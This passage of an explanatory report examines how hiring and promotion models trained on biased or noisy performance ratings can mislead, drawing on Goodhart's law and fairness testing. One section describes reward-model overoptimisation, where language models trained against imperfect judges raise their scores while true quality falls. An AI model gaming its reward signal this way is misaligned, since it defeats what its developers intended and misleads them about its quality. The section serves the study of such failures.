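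The gains came from applicants with unusual backgrounds, such as those without a referral, prior experience or an elite college degree. The company's recruiters had treated these applicants inconsistently. The model also increased the hiring of women and racial minorities. When screeners were told the model had chosen someone, they agreed in 85 percent of cases, compared with 60 percent when they judged independently. The screeners' own scores added almost nothing to the model's predictions of who would pass.

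This is strong evidence that a model trained on imperfect human decisions can choose better than the people who made them, but it is less direct evidence about performance ratings. The model learned to predict job offers, which followed several interviews with different employees, while a rating usually comes from one supervisor. Productivity meant the lines of code an engineer added or deleted, which is a narrow measure even though colleagues reviewed the code. The experiment covered one job at one location, and the 2020 draft leaves some of the comparison figures blank.

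### When past bias reverses

Bias in past hiring can even lead a model to favour the group that employers discriminated against. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call this bias reversal.

Suppose the retail chain's recruiters judge applicants partly on the impression they make in an interview, which nobody records. Among applicants with identical résumés, this impression predicts between 0 and 1 extra point of later performance, with every value equally likely for black and white applicants alike. The recruiters hire white applicants who score above 0.5 but black applicants only if they score above 0.7. The white hires average 0.75 and the black hires 0.85.

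Among these employees, black employees perform 0.10 points better than white employees with the same résumé. A model trained on their performance, with race as an input, will therefore add 0.10 to its predictions for black applicants, although black and white applicants are equally good on average. The more the recruiters discriminated, the more the model will add. By the same logic, a model could penalise a group that recruiters had deliberately favoured.

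Rambachan and Roth prove the result for a case where the outcome exists only for people who were selected, and where the selectors held one group to a different standard and used information missing from the data. They illustrate it with a simulation based on police searches in New York, so the size of the effect in hiring is unknown.

Whether the reversal happens depends on the target. If the model predicts whom the recruiters hired, or counts everyone they rejected as a failure, more discrimination lowers the group's scores. This is compatible with Cowgill's theory, which uses the second target. There, more bias also lowers the score of the stronger type, but the score can still be high enough for the model to choose that type.

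Rambachan and Roth also assume that the outcome is measured without bias, which is doubtful for a supervisor's rating. If the retail chain's supervisors underrate black employees by 0.05 points, the model still gives black applicants a bonus of 0.05. If they underrate them by 0.15, the bonus becomes a penalty of 0.05. The chain can't tell from its 2,000 ratings which case applies, because they show only the sum of the two effects.

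## Why maximising a predicted rating makes its errors worse

When the retail chain measures how well its formula fits, a prediction that is 0.3 points too high counts the same as one that is 0.3 points too low. But when it hires the applicants with the highest predictions, the two errors have different effects. An applicant whose prediction is too high, perhaps because managers from the same region once had a lenient supervisor, moves up the list and may get the job, while one whose prediction is too low moves down and may be passed over. The top of the list therefore includes a disproportionate share of applicants whose predictions are too high, even if the errors average zero over all applicants.

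This matters more when many people apply for each job. MultiCo, for example, had more than 100 applications for each trainee place, so it could take only about the top 1 percent.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people put pressure on it to control something. Goodhart's law now refers to the broader idea that a measure tends to become less informative once people make it a goal. In hiring, the pattern is the correlation between a model's scores and true performance, and an employer puts pressure on it by hiring only the people with the highest scores.

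*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The right-hand column below shows how each applies to the retail chain.

| Form | What happens | Example at the retail chain |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses scores that are too high by error | Applicants from a lenient supervisor's region fill the top of the list |
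| Extremal | The highest scores lie outside the range where the employer observed the relationship | The formula gives an applicant with 45 years in retail an absurdly high prediction |
| Causal | The employer changes something that used to go with good performance, and the link breaks | The chain puts everyone through an apprenticeship that only keen staff used to choose |
| Adversarial | People with aims of their own act on the measure | Managers stop training their deputies in order to raise this year's profit |

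Regressional and extremal effects occur when an employer selects people by score, even if nobody else knows that the model exists. Causal and adversarial effects occur only if someone changes the inputs or the measure.

### Errors among the highest scores

Suppose a model's scores correlate 0.4 with true performance and both follow a bell curve. Measured in standard deviations above the average applicant,

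average true performance of those chosen = 0.4 × average score of those chosen

| Applicants chosen | Average score | Average true performance | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.70 | 1.05 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.07 | 1.60 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 1.35 | 2.02 |

Anyone who mistook the top 1 percent of scorers for the top 1 percent of performers would expect their performance to average 2.67 standard deviations above the applicant mean, but it would average only 1.07. That is still good, at about the 86th percentile of applicants, although roughly one in eight of the people chosen would perform below average. As the employer becomes choosier, the people it hires perform better, but the shortfall also grows.

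The score also becomes less useful for comparing the people who remain. Scores within the top 1 percent differ so little that their correlation with true performance drops from 0.40 to about 0.13.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. It calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because anyone who knows how noisy a measure is can correct for it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the correction for a measure that equals the true value plus independent noise, when both follow a bell curve:

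expected true value above average = measured value above average × *V*/(*V* + *N*)

Here *V* is the variance of the true values and *N* is the variance of the noise. If the measure correlates 0.4 with the truth, the fraction is 0.4² = 0.16, so noise accounts for 84 percent of how far a person's measured value lies above the average. (The fraction is 0.16 and not 0.4 because both sides are now in the units of the measure.)

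The correction makes the employer's expectations realistic but doesn't change who gets the job, because multiplying every score by the same number keeps the candidates in the same order. A well-fitted model already corrects for random error in ratings this way, but not for shared bias or lenient ratings in one region.

The formula also implies that independent noise of this kind never makes stricter selection harmful, because the expected true value always rises with the measure, though more slowly.

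### Less gain and actual harm

A score can also mislead because it leaves out part of the job. Suppose that output and helping colleagues are normally distributed among applicants with a correlation of −0.3, and that a model scores output perfectly but ignores helping. An employer that hires the top 1 percent by score gets people who average 2.67 standard deviations above the applicant mean on output but 0.80 below it on helping (−0.3 × 2.67 = −0.80).

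Whether this is a loss overall depends on how much helping is worth. If total value is output + *w* × helping, choosing the top 1 percent changes it by

2.67 − 0.80*w*

This is negative only if *w* is greater than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, which means helping must matter more than three times as much as output. That would be unusual for a store manager, but it could be true of an airline mechanic if the omitted dimension were following safety procedures. An employer who values output and helping equally gains 1.87, which is better than hiring at random. It would have gained 3.15 by selecting on total value directly, so it loses about two fifths of the possible gain because the rating omits helping.

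If the model's predictions have a correlation of 0.4 with output and its errors are unrelated to helping, both effects shrink by the same proportion. The people chosen average 1.07 on output and −0.32 on helping, so the threshold for harm is still 3.3.

The correlation of −0.3 is also a pessimistic assumption. Viswesvaran found only positive correlations between the dimensions of job performance, partly because of halo. With a positive correlation, choosing people for their output would also raise average helping, and no weight could make selection harmful.

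If all the quantities follow a bell curve, choosing more selectively can't turn a benefit into a harm. With *w* = 4, choosing the top 1 percent on output lowers total value by 0.53, but choosing the top half already lowers it by 0.16, because output was a bad guide to total value from the start. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, derive a general version in which the error may be related to the true goal. Their formula implies that the goal keeps rising with the measure whenever the two are positively correlated overall, although the correlation among the people chosen still falls towards zero. They call this "benign" because the measure becomes uninformative without doing damage.

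### Rare but very large errors

Stricter selection can lead to worse hires when errors don't follow a bell curve. Suppose 1 in 100 applicants gets an enormous score by mistake, perhaps because the software misread a date and credited them with 200 years in retail. Their true performance is average. If the chain takes the top 1 percent, it hires only these people and does no better than chance. If it takes the top 10 percent, nine in ten of its choices are genuine high scorers. With the same correlation of 0.4 among everyone else, its hires average about 0.65 standard deviations above the typical applicant in true performance.

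A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. A very high score usually comes from good performance and a moderate error together when errors follow a bell curve, but from one huge error when errors are heavy-tailed and performance is not.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out the consequences for several distributions, assuming the error is independent of the goal.

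- If both follow a bell curve, the correlation among the top scorers falls to zero, but extremely slowly.
- If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows an exponential distribution, which has a somewhat longer tail, stricter selection eventually stops helping. They call this the weak form of Goodhart's law.
- If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, with a much heavier tail, the goal first rises and then drops sharply. They call this the strong form.
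- If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the measure works very well at the top.

One suggested rule for the power-law case is that selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation between the measure and the goal. Even with a correlation of 0.99, an employer could get worse results by selecting fewer than the top 14 percent. The rule comes from an analysis of small errors, and for correlations below about 0.7 it gives a fraction greater than 1, so it can't set a limit for a typical hiring model.

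In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyse a rule that resembles a hiring cut-off, accepting anything that scores above a threshold. They prove that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of what is accepted approaches the average of the whole pool as the threshold rises. In the limit, selecting by score is no better or worse than choosing at random. If the error is independent but light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, the benefit of selecting can grow indefinitely.

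Kwa and colleagues also note that a bounded score prevents the catastrophic case. On a scale from 1 to 4, no supervisor can overrate anyone by more than three points. Sales revenue has no such limit, so a lucky territory could put an ordinary seller far above everyone else. An employer who replaces ratings with sales to avoid supervisors' biases may get more extreme errors among the highest scorers.

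A formula can produce extreme errors even when the ratings it predicts are bounded. If the chain's managers had between 2 and 15 years in retail, and each year went with a rating 0.02 points higher, a linear formula would add 0.9 points for someone with 45 years. Nobody in the data had that much experience, so the chain doesn't know whether the relationship continues. Manheim and Garrabrant attribute this kind of extremal effect to a relationship that is roughly right in the ordinary range but fails at the extreme values that selection favours. The chain could limit these errors by capping the inputs at the highest values in its data.

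### Strict cut-offs and group gaps

A small difference between groups' average scores becomes a large difference in the share of each group that scores near the top. The table assumes that men's and women's scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and that men's average is higher. The gap of 0.30 is from the earlier example of biased supervisors' ratings, and a model trained on those ratings could produce the gap of 0.75.

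| Share of men who pass | Share of women who pass, gap of 0.30 | Share of women who pass, gap of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 23% |
| 10% | 5.7% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

With equal numbers of male and female applicants and a gap of 0.75, about 45 women pass for every 100 men at the most lenient cut-off, 21 at the middle one and 10 at the strictest. The scores are the same at each cut-off, so an employer can't judge a model's adverse impact without knowing how many people it will select.

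In that example men and women performed equally well, so the whole gap was error. A woman who just missed the cut-off would be expected to perform better than a man who just passed. But a real difference in performance of the same size would produce the same shortage of women at the top, so the shortage alone is not enough to identify its cause.

### How workers and managers respond

So far we have assumed that applicants and staff don't change their behaviour while the employer chooses among them. They may change it, and so may the employer.

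The chain's data might show that managers who did a retail apprenticeship later got higher ratings. If the chain then paid for every trainee to do one, they might learn something useful. But if the apprenticeship had predicted ratings mainly because it attracted keen people, it would no longer distinguish them from other trainees. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law. Berg and Johnston criticise HR research for often linking practices to company results without explaining the connection, and argue that AI makes this "measurement without theory" riskier. An employer who doesn't know why an input predicts good ratings can't tell whether it will still predict them after a policy change.

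Staff can also change their behaviour in response to what is rewarded. In a well-known 1975 article, the management scholar Steven Kerr described how organisations reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in a 1991 economic model that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, a bigger reward for those tasks draws effort away from the others, and a fixed wage can be better than a bonus.

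Suppose, for example, that a store manager has 40 hours a week to divide between selling and training deputies. The store's value is √(hours selling) + √(hours training), but the rating reflects only √(hours selling).

| Hours selling | Hours training | Rating | Value to the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | 2.24 | 8.15 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.47 | 8.94 |
| 40 | 0 | 6.32 | 6.32 |

At first the manager is neglecting sales, so working towards a better rating helps the store. After 20 hours, the rating keeps rising but the store does worse. This happens even though the rating measures selling perfectly.

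*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under two conditions, a machine that improves only some of the things its owner values is bound to leave the owner worse off. In the paper's model, limited resources eventually make it impossible to improve everything at once. If the machine settles on a final state, everything left out of its objective ends up at its minimum.

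- Pushing too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if each extra unit of anything is worth less and less relative to its cost, values and costs simply add up, and nothing is ever free.
- At least one omitted thing can get bad enough before it reaches its minimum.

The store roughly meets both conditions, because additional selling is worth less and less, and the harm from zero hours of training outweighs the gain from extra sales. The loss has a limit, since training can't fall below zero hours. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the owner can avoid the harm if the machine leaves everything outside its objective unchanged, or if the owner revises the objective often enough and the machine works slowly and without waste.

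Their theorem fits employees better than applicants, because a promotion model that rewards high ratings gives every manager a reason to spend less time training and more time selling. A hiring model can't shift anyone's hours in this way. More generally, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing an AI system's objective to designing an employment or business contract. In both cases, someone has to turn a broad intention into workable rewards.

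In an extreme example from sales work, US regulators found in 2016 that employees of the bank Wells Fargo, under pressure from sales goals and bonuses, had opened roughly two million accounts that customers may not have authorised. No HR algorithm caused this, but one that promoted people for the number of accounts they opened would have strengthened the incentive. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of problem a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

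Applicants can also spend effort or money changing their recorded characteristics to get a better decision, a problem computer scientists study as strategic classification. In the Treasury Board of Canada's pilot, an applicant who knew that the software counted words such as "growth" could have raised their score by saying them more often, without any change in mindset. Some responses are useful, though. An applicant who raises their score by learning bookkeeping probably also becomes a better manager.

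Supervisors may grade differently once their ratings train a model that decides promotions across the company, because a generous or harsh grade then affects more people. Salgado and Moscoso found that supervisors agree less about administrative ratings than about research ratings. The ratings the retail chain collects after introducing the model could therefore be noisier than the ones it used to build the model.

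### How a model's choices shape the next ratings

If the chain retrains its model every year, the new training data come from people the old model chose. Applicants with low predictions aren't hired, so they never receive ratings that could show the model was wrong.

*Early-Career Discrimination* (Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici, 2026) analyses when an employer corrects such a mistake. In its basic model, an employer has one task and two workers, and learns how good a worker is only by assigning them the task. The employer starts with the worker whose group has a very slightly better record. What happens next depends on the kind of news the job produces.

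In some jobs, such as high-stakes sales, entertainment and professional sport, employers learn mainly from rare successes. If an employer favours one of two workers and that worker goes for a while without a success, the employer's opinion of them falls until it matches its opinion of the other. The employer then treats both equally, so the early discrimination corrects itself. This happens sooner when the initial difference is smaller.

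In other jobs, such as Bardhi and colleagues' examples of routine surgery, flying airliners and guarding prisons, employers learn mainly from rare failures. Every day without a failure improves the employer's opinion of the favoured worker, so the other worker gets a chance only if the favoured one fails. Suppose the favoured worker has a 61 percent chance of being good and the other has a 60 percent chance. If failures reveal a bad worker almost immediately, the favoured worker keeps the job 61 percent of the time. The other gets and keeps it only if the favoured worker is bad and the other is good, which happens 0.39 × 0.60 = 23 percent of the time. A one-point difference in the chance of being good therefore becomes a 38-point difference in the chance of keeping the job.

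Scarce jobs make this worse, because an employer with plenty of openings would try both workers. Letting wages adjust doesn't solve the problem, since employers still hire the more promising group first when they can't hire everyone.

This is a theory about an employer who starts with accurate beliefs about each group, and an HR algorithm isn't quite the same. But an algorithm that always picks the highest predictions has the same weakness. At a chain where most managers get a 3 and supervisors mark people down only after something goes wrong, ratings mainly record failures, so a small early disadvantage could last.

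A second loop arises if supervisors see the scores. In Cowgill's experiment, screeners agreed with the model much more often when they knew its choice, and supervisors may also be swayed. Suppose they underrate women by 0.12 points on their own, the model reproduces the gap in full, and supervisors who see its predictions add a quarter of the predicted gap to their own. The next gap in ratings is 0.12 + 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.15. If the chain retrains the model each year, the gap approaches

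0.12/(1 − 0.25) = 0.16

The bias has grown by a third and then stopped growing. It would grow without limit only if supervisors passed on the entire predicted gap. Meanwhile, the model's predictions would match the ratings better than before, because its scores had influenced those ratings.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated software that recommended content to a user whose tastes drifted towards whatever they had already seen. The measure of success underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the software, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest measure scored only 986 on the true goal, compared with 56,539 for the best version. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the example suggestive, not compelling, and hiring has no obvious equivalent of the user's drifting tastes. But a test that assumed the wrong strength of drift failed to reveal the feedback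 between recommendations and tastes, and tests on an employer's old data have a similar limitation.

### Over-optimisation in language models

Researchers have measured these effects more precisely in language models than in hiring, because they can repeat an experiment thousands of times. A reward model learns from comparisons between answers to predict which answers people will prefer. Developers then train a language model to produce answers with high predicted scores. Like an HR algorithm trained on ratings, the reward model predicts a human judgement that someone then tries to maximise.

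Gao and colleagues ran the classic experiments in 2022. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large reward model's scores in place of the truth and trained smaller reward models to predict them. They then maximised a small model's score, either by further training the model that produced the answers or by generating *n* answers and keeping the highest-scoring one (best-of-*n*). The large model's score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

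For best-of-*n*, the true score followed the formula

true score = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers differ from the language model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at *d* = α/(2β). The researchers chose this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000. Since independent bell-curve noise can't make the true score fall, the reward models must have had errors of some other kind.

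Optimising a predicted score more strongly doesn't always lower the true score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare best-of-*n*, which picks the highest-scoring of *n* answers, to an auction, where the winner is often whoever overestimated the item most. They prove that, for a broad class of such methods, the true score can only rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise as optimisation gets stronger.

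The problem has persisted in newer systems. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models using a judge model that checked answers against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge not used in training also graded the answers. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Yang and colleagues then randomly left out some of the criteria at each step, so that meeting any single criterion would not reliably produce a high score. This reduced the fall on science questions to between 16 and 18 points.

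A more accurate judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) reported that, in creative writing experiments, judge models that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of stories than those that answered directly. But language models trained to write using the less accurate judges reached better peak results in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one run with a reasoning judge, the writer's rating on a chess-style scale rose to 803 and then fell to 501. By the same point, a writer trained using an untrained judge had reached 542. These ratings came from another model, which agreed with readers' votes on 79 percent of human-written story pairs. A limited follow-up with a different reference model was inconclusive.

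*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new data reduced over-optimisation, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds.

### How far the comparison with hiring holds

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe reward optimisation in terms close to hiring, as choosing among candidates of bell-curve quality on the basis of noisy comparisons. They prove that the gain in true quality, in standard deviations, can be at most

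√(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

Here *K* measures how selective the choice is, *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data, and *p* is the fraction of possible answers relevant to a given question. For best-of-*n*, *K* is roughly log *n* − 1. Being more selective helps only up to a point that depends on the amount of training data. Because that dependence is logarithmic, each further gain needs many times more data. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best true score grew in line with the square root of log *M*.

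The hire's expected performance also grows slowly with the number of applicants. On a bell curve, the best of 100 people averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 averages 3.85. If the employer has only scores that correlate 0.4 with performance, the top scorer's performance averages 1.00 and 1.54 standard deviations above the mean instead, so a hundred times as many applicants improves the hire by about half a standard deviation.

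The theory treats each comparison as an honest report with some noise, so it doesn't cover a prejudice that all supervisors share.

Hiring is also a milder case than training a language model. A hiring model ranks people who already exist, so it resembles best-of-*n* with a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. It can't create an applicant whose only merit is scoring well, whereas training can gradually produce a language model like that. The sharp declines measured by Yang and colleagues and by Raychev and colleagues came from training, so there is no reason to expect declines of the same size in recruitment.

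Applicants can add some of the missing optimisation pressure themselves. Someone who writes a hundred versions of a résumé and submits the one a screening tool scores highest is using best-of-*n* against the employer. Promotion is even closer to training a language model, because staff have years to learn what earns a high rating and can adjust their work a little after each appraisal.

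## Testing a model against the ratings it was trained on

Before using a model, an employer normally tests it on people whose ratings were not used to train it. The retail chain could fit its formula to 1,600 of its managers and see how well it predicts the ratings of the other 400. This reveals when a formula has merely fitted the random errors in the 1,600 ratings, because the errors in the other 400 are different. But the same supervisors rated all 2,000 managers, so a formula that has learned their shared bias, or one region's leniency, predicts the other 400 ratings better.

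### How a biased model passes

Suppose the chain tests two models on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and half of each group are good managers. Supervisors give high ratings to all 500 good male managers and to none of the weak managers. But they give low ratings to 100 of the 500 good female managers, because those women once took a career break.

- Model A has learned to predict ratings. It recommends 80 percent of the people with high ratings and 20 percent of those with low ratings. It can see career breaks, so it treats the 100 underrated women like anyone else with a low rating.
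- Model B follows true performance. It recommends 80 percent of good managers and 20 percent of weak ones, including 80 of the 100 underrated women.

For men, both models reject 20 percent of good managers, recommend 20 percent of weak ones and get 80 percent of decisions right. The table shows the results for women.

| Women | Model A, against ratings | Model A, against true performance | Model B, against ratings | Model B, against true performance |
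|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good managers rejected | 20% | 32% | 20% | 20% |
| Weak managers recommended | 20% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 74% | 74% | 80% |

The chain can see only the columns that use ratings. In those columns, Model A looks equally accurate for men and women, while Model B looks less accurate for women and seems to favour weak performers among them. The chain would choose Model A, which rejects 32 percent of the women who are good performers and 20 percent of the men who are.

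### How much error a fairness finding can survive

*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) uses almost this case as an example. A company predicts performance reviews from résumés, then checks the model for fairness against more performance reviews. The paper proposes a sensitivity analysis that calculates how far a fairness result could be from the truth if a given share of the labels were wrong.

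In the example above, 100 of the 2,000 ratings are wrong, or 5 percent. Suppose the chain knew that up to 5 percent were wrong but not which ones. Against the ratings, Model A rejects 20 percent of good managers in both groups. The true gap could be anything from 20 points against women to 23 points against men:

- If 100 highly rated men whom the model rejected were really weak, it rejected no good men at all, but still 20 percent of good women.
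- If the 80 highly rated women whom it rejected were really weak, and 20 of the low-rated men it rejected were really good, it rejected no good women and 120 of 520 good men, or 23 percent.

Fawkes and colleagues ran this kind of calculation by computer. One test used Adult, a well-known set of census records on income, and a model trained to have equal error rates across groups. They allowed up to 5 percent of the labels to be wrong and up to 5 percent of the population to be missing. Within those limits, the worst-case gap was the largest possible, so the original finding of fairness was compatible with a gap of any size.

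The percentage of wrong labels that would overturn a fairness finding depends on the data and the measure of fairness, so there is no general threshold. Across 14 datasets, comparing the share of each group that a model selects was the most robust measure, because it doesn't use the labels. Measures of how often a model's predictions come true in each group were the most fragile.

A five percent error rate is modest for performance ratings. If interrater reliability is 0.45, a single rating would put about 27 percent of employees on the wrong side of the average, judged against the opinion that supervisors share. Most of those errors would probably affect men and women alike, so the true gap would usually be far smaller than the worst case.

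An employer can narrow the range by adding assumptions. For example, Fawkes and colleagues prove that the share of good people rejected is the same whether measured against ratings or true performance, if supervisors never overrate anyone and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's decisions. This is why Model B has 20 percent in both columns. But Model A breaks the second condition, and the chain couldn't tell without knowing whom its supervisors had underrated. Fawkes and colleagues therefore advise starting the analysis with few assumptions, then adding more to see which ones change the result.

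### What a validity coefficient shows

*Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation*, a study by Liu, McNeney and colleagues at Amazon, shows what goes into a validity coefficient, the correlation between a test's scores and a criterion. The researchers asked recent hires at a large technology company to record spoken answers to five workplace scenarios, and 3,174 did so. Forty psychologists scored the answers for skills such as active listening and decision-making. The researchers then trained a language model to predict the psychologists' average scores from transcripts.

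The target was therefore the psychologists' opinion, so the researchers could use supervisors' ratings as a separate check. Supervisors filled in a survey about each participant's work, with guidance on avoiding common rating errors. The researchers dropped any ratings that a supervisor had little confidence in.

On answers left out of training, the model's scores for each skill correlated 0.66 to 0.74 with the psychologists' scores. For 290 people, the model's scores correlated only 0.08 to 0.21 with managers' ratings. The psychologists' own scores correlated 0.07 to 0.17 with the same ratings, so the software was not the main reason for the low correlations. A vendor that reported only the model's agreement with the psychologists would have made the exercise look much more useful than it appears from the managers' ratings.

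Liu and colleagues also give corrected figures of 0.17 to 0.25. They corrected for disagreement between supervisors (attenuation), using the standard reliability of 0.52, and for including only people who had already passed the company's selection process. Together, the two corrections raised the correlation between the average of all the skills and overall performance from 0.12 to 0.23. Correcting for disagreement alone would raise it to about 0.17.

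Even the corrected correlation of 0.23 is small. If scores and ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.12 means that the higher scorer of two randomly chosen people would also have the higher rating 54 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.23, this rises to 57 percent. A small improvement can still be worth having when a company hires thousands of people. In one job, adding the exercise to the company's existing tests raised the share of variance explained from 2.4 to 5.2 percent, though this result is based on only 135 people. The 0.12 correlation comes from 290 people, which gives it a margin of error of about 0.12 in either direction, so the true figure could be close to zero.

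Liu and colleagues found no significant predictive bias between ethnic groups, but their test could easily have missed a small one. They estimate that it had a 41 percent chance of detecting a small bias affecting Asian employees and a 14 percent chance of detecting one affecting black employees. The test also treats managers' ratings as correct, so it would miss a prejudice that lowered both the model's scores and the managers' ratings for one group.

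A higher validity coefficient isn't always better either, since it measures only agreement with supervisors' opinions. In the earlier example, Model A agrees with the ratings more than Model B does because it shares their bias.

### Applicants who never received a rating

All these tests also leave out the applicants the employer rejected, a problem known as selective labels. Suppose the chain had 10,000 applicants, hired 2,000 and found that 1,400 of those were good managers. The share of all applicants who would have been good managers could then be anywhere from 14 percent, if none of the 8,000 rejected applicants would have been good, to 94 percent, if all of them would have been. Fawkes and colleagues got their worst-case result with at most 5 percent of the population missing, whereas here 80 percent of the outcomes are missing. If the chain kept the rejected applicants' résumés, it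 would know what the model predicts for them, which can narrow the range.

Selection usually makes a model look less accurate than it is, because the people hired have similar scores (range restriction). Let *r* be the correlation between scores and performance among all applicants, and let *u* be the standard deviation of scores among the people hired divided by that among all applicants. If the employer hired purely by score, then

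correlation among those hired = *ru*/√(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

For example, if the chain hired the top fifth of applicants by score, *u* would be 0.47, and a correlation of 0.40 among applicants would shrink to 0.20 among the people hired. Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate the original 0.40, but this assumes that scores and performance are related in the same way among rejected applicants as among those hired. Nobody can check that without hiring some applicants who would otherwise be rejected, such as those the model is unsure about.

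Selection can also create a false correlation. Suppose half of the chain's applicants have a degree, and half show in the interview that they have a talent for managing people, but nobody records this talent. The degree and the talent are unrelated. The recruiters hire anyone who has either one. Talented managers later get ratings of 3.2 and others 2.8, whether or not they have a degree.

Managers hired without a degree all have the talent, so their ratings average 3.2. Only half of those hired with a degree have it, so their ratings average 3.0. A model trained on these ratings learns to deduct 0.2 points for a degree, even though having a degree makes no difference to performance. Testing the model on other employees would seem to confirm the deduction, because the same recruiters chose them in the same way. Better ratings wouldn't help, because the ratings in this example are already perfectly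 accurate.

### Checking whether a model predicts something else

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, January 2026) proposes a different kind of test. It compares how well a model predicts acceptable proxies for success with how well it predicts something it should not predict, such as race. The test doesn't require a record of true performance.

1. The tester lists one or more acceptable outcomes and one unacceptable outcome.
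2. For each outcome, the tester fits a curve that turns the model's score into a probability of that outcome.
3. For each person, the tester calculates a penalty for each outcome, which is larger when the probability was further from what happened.
4. A statistical test checks whether the penalties for the unacceptable outcome tend to be larger than the others. If so, the model passes. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because there may simply be too little data.

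Coston tried this test on a model that predicted law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and undergraduate grades. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 46 percent of students and the best-predicted for 2 percent. It did not pass for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91 percent. A version that Coston trained to hide race did not pass either, although its correlation with race fell from 0.39 to 0.10.

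The 91 percent is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93 percent of the students were white. If a score contained no information, Step 2 would give every student a 93 percent chance of being white and a 50 percent chance of above-median first-year grades. With the penalty Coston used, the logarithmic loss, each white student would get a penalty of 0.07 for race and 0.69 for grades. So even with an uninformative score, the penalty would be lower for race than for first-year grades for 93 percent of the students.

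In another of Coston's results, the original model gave a randomly chosen white student a higher score than a randomly chosen non-white student 89 percent of the time. It scored a student with above-median first-year grades higher than one with below-median grades only 63 percent of the time. The scores therefore separated students by race better than by the grades the model was meant to predict. This result doesn't depend on how many students were white.

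Coston also tested COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS did not pass when the unacceptable outcome was being under 25, and it narrowly missed passing for race (p = 0.0255, with a cut-off of 0.025).

Hiring is one of Coston's motivating examples, but the paper doesn't test a hiring model. The retail chain could use the method to check whether its scores predict who works in a lenient supervisor's region better than they predict ratings and sales. The method would not catch Model A if ratings were the acceptable outcome, because Model A predicts ratings well and gender badly. Coston likewise warns that passing the test doesn't show that a model measures what it should.

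### Testing résumé screening without performance records

Some employers now give résumés to a general-purpose language model, which may never have seen the employer's performance ratings. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, February 2026) describes a way to test such models by constructing pairs of résumés for which the right answer is known.

One study listed the required and preferred qualifications in 186 job advertisements. For each advertisement, a language model wrote a résumé with exactly the required qualifications, a weaker version missing one to three of them, and a stronger version that added one to three preferred qualifications. Other pairs of résumés had equal qualifications but differed in wording and in signs of race and gender, such as names or awards. The model under test could choose either applicant or decline to choose.

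When the résumés differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4, the best of nine models, chose the better applicant in 87 percent of pairs written by Claude and 93 percent of those written by Gemini. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 44 and 50 percent. With three differences, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were right 98 or 99 percent of the time. In most errors, the model declined to choose, which does less harm than choosing the weaker applicant if a person then looks at both.

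Most models did worse when the qualifications were equal, picking an applicant in more than a tenth of such pairs. When they had to choose, several models favoured black and female applicants, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so these results are better evidence about the method than about the models employers can use now.

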